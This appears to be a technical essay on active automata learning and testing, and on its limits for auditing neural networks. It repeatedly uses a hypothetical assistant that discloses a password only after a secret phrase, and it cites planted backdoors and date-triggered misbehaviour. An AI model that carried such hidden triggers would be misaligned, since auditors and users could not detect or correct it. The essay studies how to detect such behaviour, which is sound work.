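Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no learner using equivalence queries alone can learn all finite automata in polynomial time. Such a learner can still find the right automaton eventually by enumeration, and some hypotheses draw informative counterexamples, as "it always refuses" does for the assistant. But the proof constructs a teacher whose counterexamples are all true and nearly useless, however the learner chooses its hypotheses. The proof does not rely on any unproven assumption about computation.

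The inputs are binary strings made of *n* blocks, each with two *n*-bit halves. A target chooses one position in each block and accepts a string if, in every block, the two halves have the same bit at the chosen position. There are *n*ⁿ such targets, and an automaton for each needs at most 3*n*² + 2 states. The learner then proposes an automaton of moderate size.

- If it rejects a string in which every block has two identical halves, the teacher returns that string. Every target accepts it, so the learner has not eliminated any of them.
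- If it accepts all such strings, it must make a different mistake. An automaton with too few states to remember *n* bits confuses some half with another that differs from it in more than a quarter of its bits. It therefore accepts a string in which the halves of every block differ that much, and the teacher returns this string. At most a (3/4)ⁿ fraction of the targets accept it, and the learner eliminates only those.

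For *n* = 100, (3/4)ⁿ is about one in three trillion. Angluin calls these strings approximate fingerprints, because few targets classify them the same way the hypothesis does.

The theorem depends heavily on requiring the learner to write its hypotheses as automata. If the learner could propose any set of strings, it could choose the strings that a majority of the remaining targets accept, and each counterexample would eliminate at least half of those targets. For *n* = 100, 665 queries would be enough. A short program can compute the first of these majority sets by multiplying together the fraction of matching bits in each block, but no automaton of moderate size can. An investigator who writes descriptions as code is therefore not bound by this result, although the teacher would have to judge whether an arbitrary program matches the target. The theorem also leaves open whether a learner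 could find an approximately faithful description.

### Premises, and how far a neural network meets them

L\*'s guarantee holds only if the target is a finite automaton over a known alphabet. The learner must be able to reset the target to its starting state before every query, and the answers must be correct and repeatable. The teacher must also be able to confirm a correct hypothesis and give a counterexample to a wrong one.

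A neural network with finite precision and bounded memory has finitely many states, but the number can be enormous. A small recurrent network that carries 100 16-bit numbers from one step to the next can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ internal states. Many of these may behave identically, and the number of queries L\* needs depends only on how many behave differently, but that number is usually not known in advance. If it is very large, L\* will keep proposing larger and larger automata, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any of them before the last.

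The lower bound above also grows with the size of the alphabet. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a machine of 1,000 states, it is about 25 billion queries. Large alphabets are a problem for learning models of ordinary software too. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) still describes scaling to larger models, particularly ones with many possible inputs, as the main challenge.

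The usual remedy is to group inputs into a few coarse symbols, such as "anything else" in the table for the two-state assistant. Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, warns that such a translation can lose information, so that the final model misses critical behavior. If one of the messages grouped under "anything else" also unlocks the password, the assistant will seem to respond inconsistently to that symbol. Or the investigator may never send that message, and the model will look correct even though it misses this behavior.

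A neural network is easy to reset. An investigator can clear a chatbot's context and start a new conversation with almost no effort, whereas Frohme describes embedded devices for which a reset means restarting a slow simulator. An agent that keeps notes or changes files is harder to reset, because the investigator has to restore those too. Some algorithms work without a reset, but they often require that every state be reachable from every other. The two-state assistant doesn't meet this condition, because it stays open once someone has used the phrase. An investigator without a reset could never again study how it behaves when guarded.

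Repeatability depends on how the investigator runs the network. L\* normally makes each query once and never rechecks the answer. If the teacher in the run above had wrongly answered yes to *ba*, the row for *b* would have been (1,1), which matches no other row, and the learner would have added a fourth state that the target does not have. A language model that samples its replies often gives different answers to the same question. Always taking the most probable token mostly fixes this, though rounding occasionally changes an answer. However, the investigator then learns only how the model replies under that setting, and may miss behavior that appears in one conversation out of fifty when the model samples.

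The truthfulness of answers to membership queries is less of a problem than it sounds, because whatever the network outputs on an input is, by definition, its behavior on that input. Generalizing from test conversations to real ones is more doubtful. A conversation that contains signs of being a test is a different input from a real one, and the network may respond differently to it.

The assumption that a teacher can answer equivalence queries fails for arbitrary black boxes. Frohme notes that no procedure can decide whether a hypothesis is equivalent to such a system, so engineers approximate equivalence queries with large numbers of membership queries. A learner can sometimes do without equivalence queries if it has other information about the target. In the same paper as their lower bound, Kruger and colleagues present an algorithm that needs none, provided that some sequence of at most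 *h* inputs separates any two different states. They report that *h* is often just 1 or 2 in practical applications.

The password assistant is harder to learn. The investigator can distinguish its starting state from the state it reaches after the first word of the phrase only by sending the second word, the third word and then the request, so *h* is 3. There are 1,001³, or about a billion, sequences of that length, and a longer phrase would mean a larger *h*. An investigator who assumed that *h* was 2 would stop with a one-state machine that always refuses.

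## Testing a description when no one can confirm it

A real network comes with no teacher to correct a wrong description, so investigators have to look for counterexamples themselves with membership queries. They can draw the inputs at random or construct them systematically from the proposed description. Theorems support both methods, but they depend on assumptions that the tests cannot supply. Random sampling requires an assumption about where future inputs will come from, and systematic testing requires one about how complicated the target is.

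### Random samples in place of a teacher

Under the PAC standard, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner must work for every target in a class, every input distribution *D*, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. In each case, it must halt and, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples it draws, give a description with error at most ε. The learner does not have to know *D*, but it must be able to sample from it.

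Angluin showed how to turn any exact learner that relies on equivalence queries, such as L\*, into a PAC learner. When the learner makes its *i*-th equivalence query, the investigator draws

*m*ᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

inputs from *D*, rounded up, and runs the target on each. Any input on which the target and the hypothesis differ becomes the counterexample. If there is none, the investigator answers yes and the learner stops.

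The formula follows from asking how a bad hypothesis could survive.

1. Suppose the *i*-th hypothesis has an error above ε. Each sample then misses the problem with probability less than 1 − ε, so *m* independent samples all miss it with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. Because 1 − ε is at most e⁻ᵋ, this probability is less than e⁻ᵋᵐ. Setting *m* = *m*ᵢ makes it at most δ/2ⁱ.
3. The learner may submit many bad hypotheses, and any of them could slip through. The chance that at least one does is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which adds up to δ.

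The term *i* ln 2 is there because of the third step. If the sample size stayed the same, a learner that kept submitting bad hypotheses would eventually get one accepted.

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first equivalence query takes 5,299 samples and the tenth takes 11,537. All ten together take 84,180, which is practical for most networks. Lowering δ to one in a million for more confidence raises the first query's sample count only to 14,509, but reducing ε tenfold for more accuracy requires ten times as many samples.

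Researchers still use this rule. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* uses it instead of an earlier method that searched a recurrent network's internal states for counterexamples, so that the learner can work on any network it can query. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) applies it to Sancus, a security architecture for small processors, and proves that the learned model is an ε-approximation with probability at least 1 − δ. Its samples come from an algorithm that assembles attacks and trusted components piece by piece. The guarantee therefore covers attacks in the proportions that algorithm generates, which a real attacker has no reason to follow.

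A learner can meet the PAC standard while getting wrong the one fact an auditor needs. An example is the password check that accepts a single string of *n* bits. Angluin showed that the number of samples a PAC learner needs grows only in proportion to *n*. The learner names the accepted string if it has seen it, and otherwise guesses any string it has not seen rejected. If the secret is long and the samples are uniformly random, the learner will almost certainly have to guess, and the guess will almost certainly be wrong. It still counts as a success, because the true and guessed strings are both so rare that the description hardly ever makes an error.

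### What a clean test record leaves open

If a finished description has a true error rate of *p*, the chance that it passes all *N* random tests is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is very close to 3/*N*. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

An upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the error rate is a weak guarantee for a widely used system, since that rate would mean 300,000 failures over a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the investigator would need about three billion tests without a failure.

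The tests also have to use new samples. An investigator who writes a description to fit 10,000 outputs cannot use those outputs to claim the bound, because the description could not have failed on them. Angluin's procedure avoids this problem by drawing new samples for every hypothesis.

A change in the inputs between testing and use can weaken a test result more than a small sample does. If no input is more than *c* times as likely in use as it was in testing, an error of at most ε in testing becomes an error of at most *c*ε in use. For *c* = 10, 3 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 1,000, which may be tolerable. But if the tests were random three-word openings and the user is the thief who knows the phrase, *c* is a billion and the bound is useless. The 10,000 tests had only a one in 100,000 chance of including the phrase. If an input that occurs in use has no chance of appearing in testing, no value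 of *c* is large enough.

### Tests built from the hypothesis

In conformance testing, the tester treats the proposed state machine as a specification and works out which input sequences would reveal a target that deviates from it. This does not require a distribution over inputs. No finite set of tests can catch every possible deviation, as Vaandrager and Melse (2025) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, because if the longest test has *N* inputs, a faulty machine can behave correctly for *N* inputs and go wrong on the next one.

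Testers therefore choose a fault domain, the set of machines they will consider as possible targets. A test set is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes all the tests is equivalent to the hypothesis. The traditional fault domain contains all machines with at most *n*′ states, where the hypothesis has *n* states.

M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a way to construct complete test sets for this domain in the 1970s. It is known as the W-method, and Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give a clear account of it. The tester first derives two sets of words from the hypothesis. A state cover contains the empty word and, for each reachable state, a word that leads to it. A characterization set also contains the empty word and, for any two states that behave differently, a word that one accepts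 and the other rejects. To allow for *r* = *n*′ − *n* extra states, the tester runs every word made of

- a word from the state cover, which takes the machine to a known state,
- then any sequence of up to *r* + 1 symbols, which explores from there,
- then a word from the characterization set, which checks where the machine has ended up.

One example is the three-state automaton that accepts words whose number of *a*'s is divisible by three. It has a state cover {ε, *a*, *aa*} and a characterization set {ε, *a*}. If the target has at most three states, the middle part needs no more than one symbol, and the method yields 11 different words. L\* had already queried all 11 in the run described earlier, so an investigator who knew that the target had at most three states could have skipped the final equivalence query.

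Without that knowledge, the number of test words grows quickly. The same hypothesis takes 12,287 words if the target may have ten extra states, and about 12.6 million if it may have twenty. Each extra state multiplies the work by about *k*, the number of input symbols (two in this example), because the tests have to include all *k*ʳ sequences of length *r* in the middle. For 100 possible inputs and three extra states, *k*ʳ is 100³, or one million. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) puts the total work on the order of *n*²*n*′*k*ʳ⁺¹.

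### Why no cleverer test avoids the cost

The exponential growth is unavoidable for any method, including the W-method. Edward Moore's 1956 paper contained an example that forces it, a machine that works like a combination lock. In the version that Peled and colleagues use, the *n* states form a chain. In every state but the last, one symbol moves the machine forward and every other symbol sends it back to the start. The last state differs from the rest only in that it accepts no further input.

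If a tester makes fewer than *k*ⁿ⁻¹ moves on a machine that never gets stuck, at least one sequence of *n* − 1 symbols does not occur in the record. A lock with that sequence as its combination would have produced the same record, so a tester who declares the machine free of the fault would have declared the lock free of it too. Choosing each test based on previous answers does not help, because every answer is the same until the lock opens.

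The lock can also be a small addition to an otherwise correct machine. Yannakakis (2006) draws it this way in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* and shows that each extra state multiplies the length of the test by the number of inputs. The password assistant has this form, since it consists of an assistant that always refuses and an attached lock.

| Hidden condition | Choices per step | Steps | Trials needed in the worst case |
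|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit combination | 10 | 6 | 1 million |
| Three-word phrase | 1,000 | 3 | 1 billion |
| Five-token phrase | 100,000 | 5 | 10²⁵ |

A computer can quickly try every six-digit combination. Finding the five-token phrase the same way would take about 317 million years at a billion trials per second, though a machine that reads one token at a time needs only six states to recognize it.

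These figures count queries, so they don't depend on any unproved conjecture about computational difficulty, and a better algorithm for processing the answers would not reduce them. Peled and colleagues point out that, by contrast, a tester who guesses the combination correctly can demonstrate the fault in roughly *n* + *k* steps. Similarly, a former employee who remembers the five-token phrase could save an auditor 10²⁵ trials.

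### Limiting depth instead of the number of states

Vaandrager and Melse object to the traditional fault domain because testers rarely have grounds for assuming a small limit on the number of states. Adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double that number. In 1964, Frederick Hennie asked for tests that would stay practical when the number of states might "increase appreciably", and Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption in response.

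Let *A* be a set of input sequences, normally a state cover for the hypothesis. The new fault domain contains every machine whose states can all be reached by a sequence from *A* followed by at most *d* arbitrary inputs. The assumption is that any unknown states lie close to known ones, however many of them there are. (To include everything that the traditional guarantee covers, Vaandrager and Melse also add the machines in which two different sequences from *A* lead to equivalent states.)

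The gain can be large. An earlier project had learned a model, with 55 states and 13 inputs, of the software that handles network connections in the FreeBSD operating system. Allowing two extra states covers machines with up to 57 states, while allowing a depth of two covers some machines with as many as 9,309. The tests don't have to change, because Vaandrager and Melse proved that test sets from the W-method and several related methods already provide the stronger guarantee.

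Three other well-known methods, H, SPY and SPYH, do not always provide it. One counterexample is a turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again after a push. SPYH generates five tests for it, which catch every faulty machine with up to three states. A faulty five-state machine passes all five tests, although each of its extra states is one step from a known state. It goes wrong on the ordinary sequence coin, push, coin, push.

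Limiting depth does not make the password assistant any easier to test. If the assistant reads one token at a time, the state in which it will disclose the password is five inputs from the start, so the tester needs *d* = 5 and has to try all 10²⁵ phrases. If each message counts as a single input, that state is only one input away, but there are at least 10²⁵ possible inputs, and a complete test set has to include every one.

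Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often the faults in real systems fall within their fault domains. They cite one experiment in which Hübner and colleagues planted bugs in software for a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test sets from the W-method and a close relative found more of the bugs than random testing did, even when the faulty behavior lay outside the fault domain. So these tests can be useful even when their assumption fails, although their guarantee no longer applies.

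### Whether anyone can establish complete faithfulness

The argument that an investigator cannot know a description to be exactly faithful has three premises:

1. The investigator's queries leave some inputs untried.
2. A network could give the same answers on every tried input and a different answer on an untried one.
3. Nothing else that the investigator knows rules out such a network.

The premise about untried inputs does not hold for some networks. The small networks that add modulo 59 take only 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers, so an investigator can run every pair and check in seconds whether a description is completely faithful. No one can do this for a language model with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

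Trivially, some mathematical function matches the record and differs elsewhere. The premise about rival networks is stronger because it requires that a network of the relevant kind could compute such a function. Jagielski and colleagues' construction supports this premise, since it needs only nine units to confine a behavior to one image in 16.8 million. A large language model has far more capacity than it needs to store a five-token phrase.

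The premise about other knowledge is the most open to dispute. An investigator might know a lot about how developers trained the network and have good reason to think that nobody planted a phrase. Suppose one assistant in a hundred has a secret three-word phrase. If the investigator tries a thousand different openings and the assistant refuses every time, the probability that it has a phrase is still almost exactly one in a hundred. The investigator can reasonably be 99% confident that the assistant always refuses, but almost all of that confidence comes from knowing how people build assistants, not from the tests.

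Access to a network's internals can help, but it does not guarantee that an equivalence query can be answered. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) describes an attempt to build a teacher for L\* from a network's internal states. The method divides those states into regions to form a simplified version of the network, then compares that version with the proposed automaton. When the two disagree on a word, the method runs the network on that word to find out whether the automaton is wrong or the regions are too coarse. Even if the two agree on every word, the automaton may still differ from the network. For some networks, the process also took a long time and produced automata with more than 30,000 states, so the researchers had to limit its time or the automaton's size.

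When no limit on the target's number of states is known, Peled and colleagues suggest testing for larger and larger targets until time runs out. If every test passes, the tester can conclude only that either the description is correct or the target has more states than the tests allowed for. For a network, the second is usually more likely if the description is short and the tests allow for only a few extra states.

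Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*. They call the assumptions needed for certainty "typically unrealistic" and aim to find bugs quickly instead. Their method checks each intermediate hypothesis against a list of safety requirements rather than waiting for a finished model. On 77 models of real protocol software and controllers, where learning the full model was possible, it found violations with 3.4% of the queries the usual approach needed.

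### Are real hidden conditions broader than a phrase?

Peled and colleagues call combination locks "rather pathological" and prove that typical machines are much easier to test. If a machine's transitions and outputs are all chosen at random, the probability that a tester will find any error in polynomial time approaches 1 as the machine grows. In such machines, a tester can get from one state to any other state reachable from it in a few steps, and can tell two states apart with very short inputs.

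However, training does not choose a network's transitions at random, and someone who plants a secret behavior will make it hard to trigger. The theorem also applies only to finding errors that exist. To be certain there are none, the tester still needs a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of possible extra states.

A better version of the objection is that hidden behaviors in real models usually depend on something general, such as a topic, that can come up in many ways. The secret geopolitical loyalty in AuditBench is an example. If one random conversation in 10,000 triggers the behavior, then 30,000 random conversations have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. An investigator who suspects the topic can find the behavior much sooner by asking about that topic.

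The objection is right that testing can uncover many realistic hidden behaviors, provided the investigator recognizes them when they appear. But this does not show that a description is completely faithful, because omitting even one narrow exception makes it inexact, and finding every broad exception would not rule out narrow ones.

Tests can also miss a broad condition. A model that misbehaves whenever the date is 2028 or later would do so in every conversation that shows the current date from then on, but an investigator who tests it on conversations recorded in 2026 would probably never see it misbehave. Similarly, even if a trillion different five-token phrases unlocked the password, random guessing would take about ten trillion attempts on average to find one.

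## Model learning applied to software and to neural networks

Engineers have used L\* and its successors on real software for more than twenty years, even though no one can answer the algorithms' equivalence queries. They call this model learning and use it mainly to find bugs, because even a model that is far from complete can expose one. Researchers have also tried the same algorithms on neural networks, where they worked well on small networks that had learned simple rules but poorly on most others.

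### Learner, mapper and tester

The learner sends inputs to the program. It resets the program after every query, as *Model Learning* explains, so that no answer depends on an earlier query. A separate tester looks for counterexamples to each hypothesis, usually with conformance tests, and learning ends when the tester finds none.

A mapper between the learner and the program turns each symbol of a small alphabet into a real message, and each reply back into a symbol. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, a client opens a connection with a message that contains fresh random numbers, and later messages depend on encryption keys that both sides have computed. The learner sends the symbol for "open a connection", and the mapper chooses the random numbers, keeps track of the keys and reports the type of each reply. Without a mapper, every choice of random numbers would count as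 a separate input.

An investigator could build a mapper for the password assistant too. It would turn "request for the password" into a sentence such as "What is the password?" and sort the replies into refusals, disclosures and everything else.

Small alphabets matter because the number of conformance tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. In 2017, the practical limit was about 100 inputs. In 2025, Pellen and colleagues used some models with up to 200, but for the largest alphabets they could run standard conformance tests only to a depth of two arbitrary inputs beyond the known states.

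### What learned models have revealed

In *Formal Models of Bank Cards for Free* (2013), Aarts, de Ruiter and Poll learned models of the payment software on bank and credit cards from several European countries. Learning each model took 855 to 1,696 queries, including the tests, and the models had four to eight states. The cards all implemented the same family of payment protocols, but each had a different model, except the Dutch cards, which ran identical applications. The researchers noticed some peculiarities but no security problems.

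Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the buttons of a card reader for internet banking, and learned a four-state model of the reader that revealed a security flaw. The newer version of the reader had a three-state model without the flaw.

De Ruiter and Poll tested nine implementations of TLS in 2015 and found new security flaws in three of them. The models they learned had 6 to 16 states, few enough for a person to read. In the model of Java's implementation, a shortcut around the normal procedure led to the state where the two sides exchange data. Both sides then treated the connection as secure, although anyone on the line could read and alter the client's data. After the developers released a fix, de Ruiter and Poll learned a model of the new version and confirmed that the shortcut was gone.

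Some bugs appear only when two programs interact. Fiterău-Broștean, Janssen and Vaandrager learned models of the Linux, Windows and FreeBSD implementations of TCP, the protocol that manages most internet connections. They then gave the models to a model checker, a program that determines whether every possible behavior of a state machine meets a stated requirement. The model checker could explore all the possible interactions between, for example, a Linux client and a Windows server. The researchers found several departures from the TCP standard, including a Windows client that could abort a connection it should have closed normally.

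Philips was replacing old software that starts up and shuts down a radiology system, and the new version had to behave exactly like the old one. With no specification to check against, Schuts and colleagues learned a model of each version and had a program compare the two models. Whenever the models differed on an input sequence, the team ran that sequence on both versions of the software. If a model was wrong, the learner corrected it. If the versions did differ, the engineers decided which behavior they wanted and changed the software. The comparison exposed problems in both versions.

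### Checking requirements before the model is finished

Most of these projects learned the best model they could and only then looked for violations. In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis had proposed a more efficient method called black-box checking. It needs a list of requirements in a form a model checker can use, such as "the server never sends data before the client has logged in". The method handles each hypothesis as follows.

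1. The model checker looks for an input sequence on which the hypothesis violates a requirement.
2. If there is one, the learner runs it on the real program. Either the program also violates the requirement, which means that the search has found a bug, or the program behaves differently from the hypothesis, which gives the learner a counterexample.
3. If the hypothesis meets every requirement, the tester starts looking for differences between the hypothesis and the program.

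A single query in the second step is useful whatever its result. The resource-intensive tests in the third step are needed only when there is no further reason to suspect the hypothesis is wrong.

Pellen and colleagues found that black-box checking reduces test queries more than learning queries. For requirements that a program violated, it used on average 27.2% of the learning queries needed to learn the full model, but only 1.9% of the test queries. If anything, these figures understate the saving, because the programs were simulations of known models, so in most experiments the researchers could stop as soon as the hypothesis was correct. An engineer with an unknown program would have to keep testing. The method saves nothing on a requirement that the program meets, because there is no violation to find.

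They also compared black-box checking with tests derived from the requirements alone, without a learned model. On some of the simpler benchmarks, black-box checking found every violation in all fifty repetitions, with 260 queries on average. The other tests missed about 30% of the violations, despite a budget ten times as large. A learned model helps because it records how to reach states deep inside the program, which random inputs seldom reach.

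The largest models in the study came from controller software at ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. One program had 3,966 states, but hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to show that it violated 5 of its 17 requirements. Learning such programs completely is much harder. Kruger, Junges and Rot had earlier set aside the 7 largest of the 30 ASML-based programs and fully learned only 15 of the other 23.

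Across all thirty, black-box checking found 94% of the violations. The researchers could calculate this percentage because they already knew which requirements the programs violated. An engineer without that knowledge could not have distinguished the 6% that it missed from requirements that the programs met.

The password assistant is an example where black-box checking is likely to miss a violation. Suppose the requirement is that the assistant never discloses the password. The hypothesis "it always refuses" meets this requirement, so the model checker finds no suspicious sequence to test. The search then falls back on conformance testing, which may need to try a billion phrases. Black-box checking is very good at finding bugs that already appear in a small, partly correct model, but the hidden behavior of a combination lock appears in the model only after a query has found the combination.

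### How much the mapper decides

The models of TLS are small partly because the mappers leave out so much detail. If a mapper sends only well-formed messages, the learner cannot find a flaw that requires a malformed one, such as a message that gives a false length for its contents. More tests would not help, because the learner has no symbol for that message. The final model describes the program together with the mapper, which is usually written by hand.

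Tomte, a tool developed by Aarts and colleagues, automates part of this work. It starts by ignoring all the data in a message and adds distinctions when the program seems to behave inconsistently. Suppose the program is a queue that holds two items and rejects duplicates, and the learner's only symbols are "push" and "pop". After two pushes, two pops return two items if the mapper happened to push different values, but only one item if it pushed the same value twice. To resolve this inconsistency, the tool needs separate symbols for pushing a new value and repeating an old one.

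*LearnLib*, a 2025 review by Frohme, Howar and Steffen of the best-known library for model learning, describes a more general version. This version groups inputs that appear to have the same effect and gives an input its own symbol only when a difference emerges. It works as long as the inputs fall into finitely many groups. The library also includes L#, a recent algorithm that chooses each input in a query based on the replies so far, so that one query can distinguish more states. Pellen and colleagues also used L#, in a Python library called AALpy, which is the only other actively developed tool that Frohme and colleagues know of.

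Automatic refinement can correct a mapper only after an inconsistency or a counterexample reveals an error, so it would not help an investigator whose mapper never sends the assistant's secret phrase. With a language model, the investigator has to decide in advance which differences between messages matter, which is often what they were hoping to learn from the audit.

### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

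Small networks that read sequences of letters or digits need no mapper, because their inputs already come from a small alphabet. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav applied L\* to such networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its state vector, from each symbol to the next. Their method searches for counterexamples by dividing the possible state vectors into regions, each of which should correspond to a single state of the proposed automaton.

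1. The method feeds symbols to the network and follows the same symbols through the automaton, starting with the shortest sequences. If the two disagree about whether to accept a sequence, that sequence is a counterexample.
2. Sometimes two sequences *u* and *v* lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. The method then finds a suffix *s* for which the automaton accepts only one of *us* and *vs*, and runs the network on both.
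3. If the automaton is wrong about *us* or *vs*, the method returns that sequence as a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network itself treats *u* and *v* differently, so the region was too coarse and the method splits it.

Because the method always runs the network before it reports a disagreement, every counterexample it returns is genuine.

The space starts as one region, and most splits add only one more. This makes the method fast but prone to stopping too early, because one region can match an automaton with a single state. The researchers therefore supplied one accepted and one rejected sequence at the start and made the first split much finer than the rest.

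On seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states over two letters, the method recovered the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds. A second test used 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata with up to ten states and three letters. In 36 cases, the method found exactly the language the network had been trained to recognize. In one case, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. Some of the networks had state vectors of 500 numbers, but their size mattered much less than how simple their behavior was.

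Balanced parentheses were a harder test. The alphabet had 26 letters and the two parentheses, and every opening parenthesis needed a matching closing one. No finite automaton can recognize this language for unlimited nesting, so each hypothesis was correct only up to some depth, and each useful counterexample increased that depth by one. In 400 seconds, the method reached a depth of eight. When the researchers replaced it with random sampling, the learner reached a depth of only two on one network and three on another. Random sampling rarely produces deeply nested parentheses, since a particular six-symbol sequence such as ((())) appears on average once in about 482 million random sequences of that length.

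This is good evidence that access to a network's internals can speed up the search for counterexamples. But uniform random sampling is a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't show how the method would compare with conformance tests, which use the hypothesis to reach deep states without looking inside the network.

### When the network has not learned a simple rule

One of the networks had learned to recognize simple email addresses. It made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples, but within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The learner kept adding states to account for such mistakes. After about three minutes it had a 134-state automaton that agreed with the network on the training examples hardly more often than chance. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one it had been given.

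Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav describe more cases like this in a later, extended version of the work. A small automaton describes the language the network should have learned, but the automaton they extract is large and complicated because the network has learned something else. An investigator who wants a short description then has to give up exact faithfulness. For example, the description "it accepts email addresses" was right on all 2,000 test examples, but the network also accepts "25.net", which is not an email address.

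Mayr and Yovine's 2018 method allows such errors by design. It also runs L\* on a network, but answers equivalence queries by random sampling under the PAC standard and needs no access to the network's internals. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020) uses the same kind of sampling to produce a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "every *a* is eventually followed by a *b*". The formula may be wrong in a few cases but is simpler than an exact explanation. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) applies black-box checking to networks without aiming for a complete description.

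The PAC guarantee again depends on the sampling distribution. In the email experiment, fewer than one in 800,000 random strings over the 38 characters ends like an address. If the network had learned the task perfectly, an automaton that rejects every string would therefore satisfy the guarantee for ε = 0.001.

### Transformers

The same approach works on transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, once some of their activations are chosen to serve as the state vector. This choice is needed because a transformer can look back at the whole sequence each time it produces an output, instead of carrying a state vector from symbol to symbol. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the output layer and then proceed much as Weiss and her colleagues did. (A Moore machine is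 a finite automaton that gives each state a label, which may be more informative than "accept" or "reject".) Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, instead trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracted an automaton from the imitation. Any mistake in the imitation can end up in the automaton, and the automaton's states correspond to the recurrent network's internals instead of the transformer's.

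Adriaensen and Maene's transformers were tiny, with a single layer and 16 numbers to represent each position, and read only 0s and 1s. The researchers trained them on sequences of 32 symbols and tested them on sequences of 100. For five of the seven languages, the method recovered the intended machine in all three runs, usually in about a fifth of a second.

The transformers failed to learn parity, the language of sequences with an odd number of 1s, and on average made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. In two of the three runs, however, the method stopped almost at once and returned the correct two-state machine for parity, because it had searched for counterexamples only among short sequences, on which the transformers did behave correctly. The extracted machines were poor models of the transformers. Near the end of the long sequences, they agreed with the transformers only about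 half the time, which is no better than chance for two states.

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. Their results support this, but an investigator usually doesn't know whether the network has learned what its developers intended, and a reliable answer matters most when it hasn't.

In another experiment, the extracted machines revealed a failure that a common accuracy measure can miss. The researchers trained transformers only on sequences in the target language. One language contained only sequences of 1s, so the transformers never saw a 0 in training. The extracted machine had no rejecting state, and it matched the transformers perfectly on the test sequences. The transformers had therefore generalized too broadly. Gold's setting shows that positive examples can never correct this kind of mistake.

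### Wrong answers

In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) measured how many wrong answers an algorithm closely related to L\* can tolerate. They generated random automata with 20 to 60 states, flipped a small share of the answers, and replaced equivalence queries with tests on random samples. Flipped answers stayed flipped when the learner repeated a query. The learner rarely found a hypothesis that passed all the tests, so they usually had to stop it after 250 rounds.

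| Answers flipped | Words on which the learned automaton differed from the original |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

The learned automaton was far less accurate than the answers it was learned from when one answer in a hundred was wrong, but far more accurate when one in a thousand was wrong, because the learner had then recovered the original rule and ignored most of the errors. The change came at around one wrong answer in 400.

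When a language model samples its replies, an investigator can reduce errors by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If each reply is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, the majority of nine replies is wrong less than one time in a thousand, an error rate the learner can tolerate. However, a majority vote hides rare behavior, as does always taking the most probable token.

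Errors that follow a rule affect the learner differently. Ye and colleagues also added exceptions that depended on a running total of values assigned to the letters, which a finite automaton can track only up to a fixed limit. The learner never recovered the original automaton, and its result was usually closer to the version with the exceptions. Ye and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted to recover a clean specification from a faulty system. An auditor would probably count it as a success, because systematic exceptions are part of the network's behavior and a faithful description should include them.

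Their last experiment is more worrying for an auditor. The original automaton rejected every word that began with a certain forbidden sequence, but the faulty system accepted about half of those words at random. Ye and colleagues report that the learned automaton was somewhat closer to one that rejected all such words than to one that accepted them all, and they present this as evidence that the algorithm can partly remove pathological behavior. If the system were a deployed network, the learned automaton would leave out some of its misbehavior. The size of the effect is uncertain because the published distances are inconsistent. In one group, the learned automaton is on average 0.0029 from the automaton that rejects all such words and 0.0038 from the one that accepts them all, but those two are 0.0080 apart, which is more than the sum of the other two distances.

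### Comparing a network with an automaton when the weights are known

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that for recurrent networks with ReLU units and unlimited numerical precision, no general algorithm can prove from the weights alone that a proposed automaton matches the network. The networks were language models that assign a number to each string, normally its probability, and the automata did the same.

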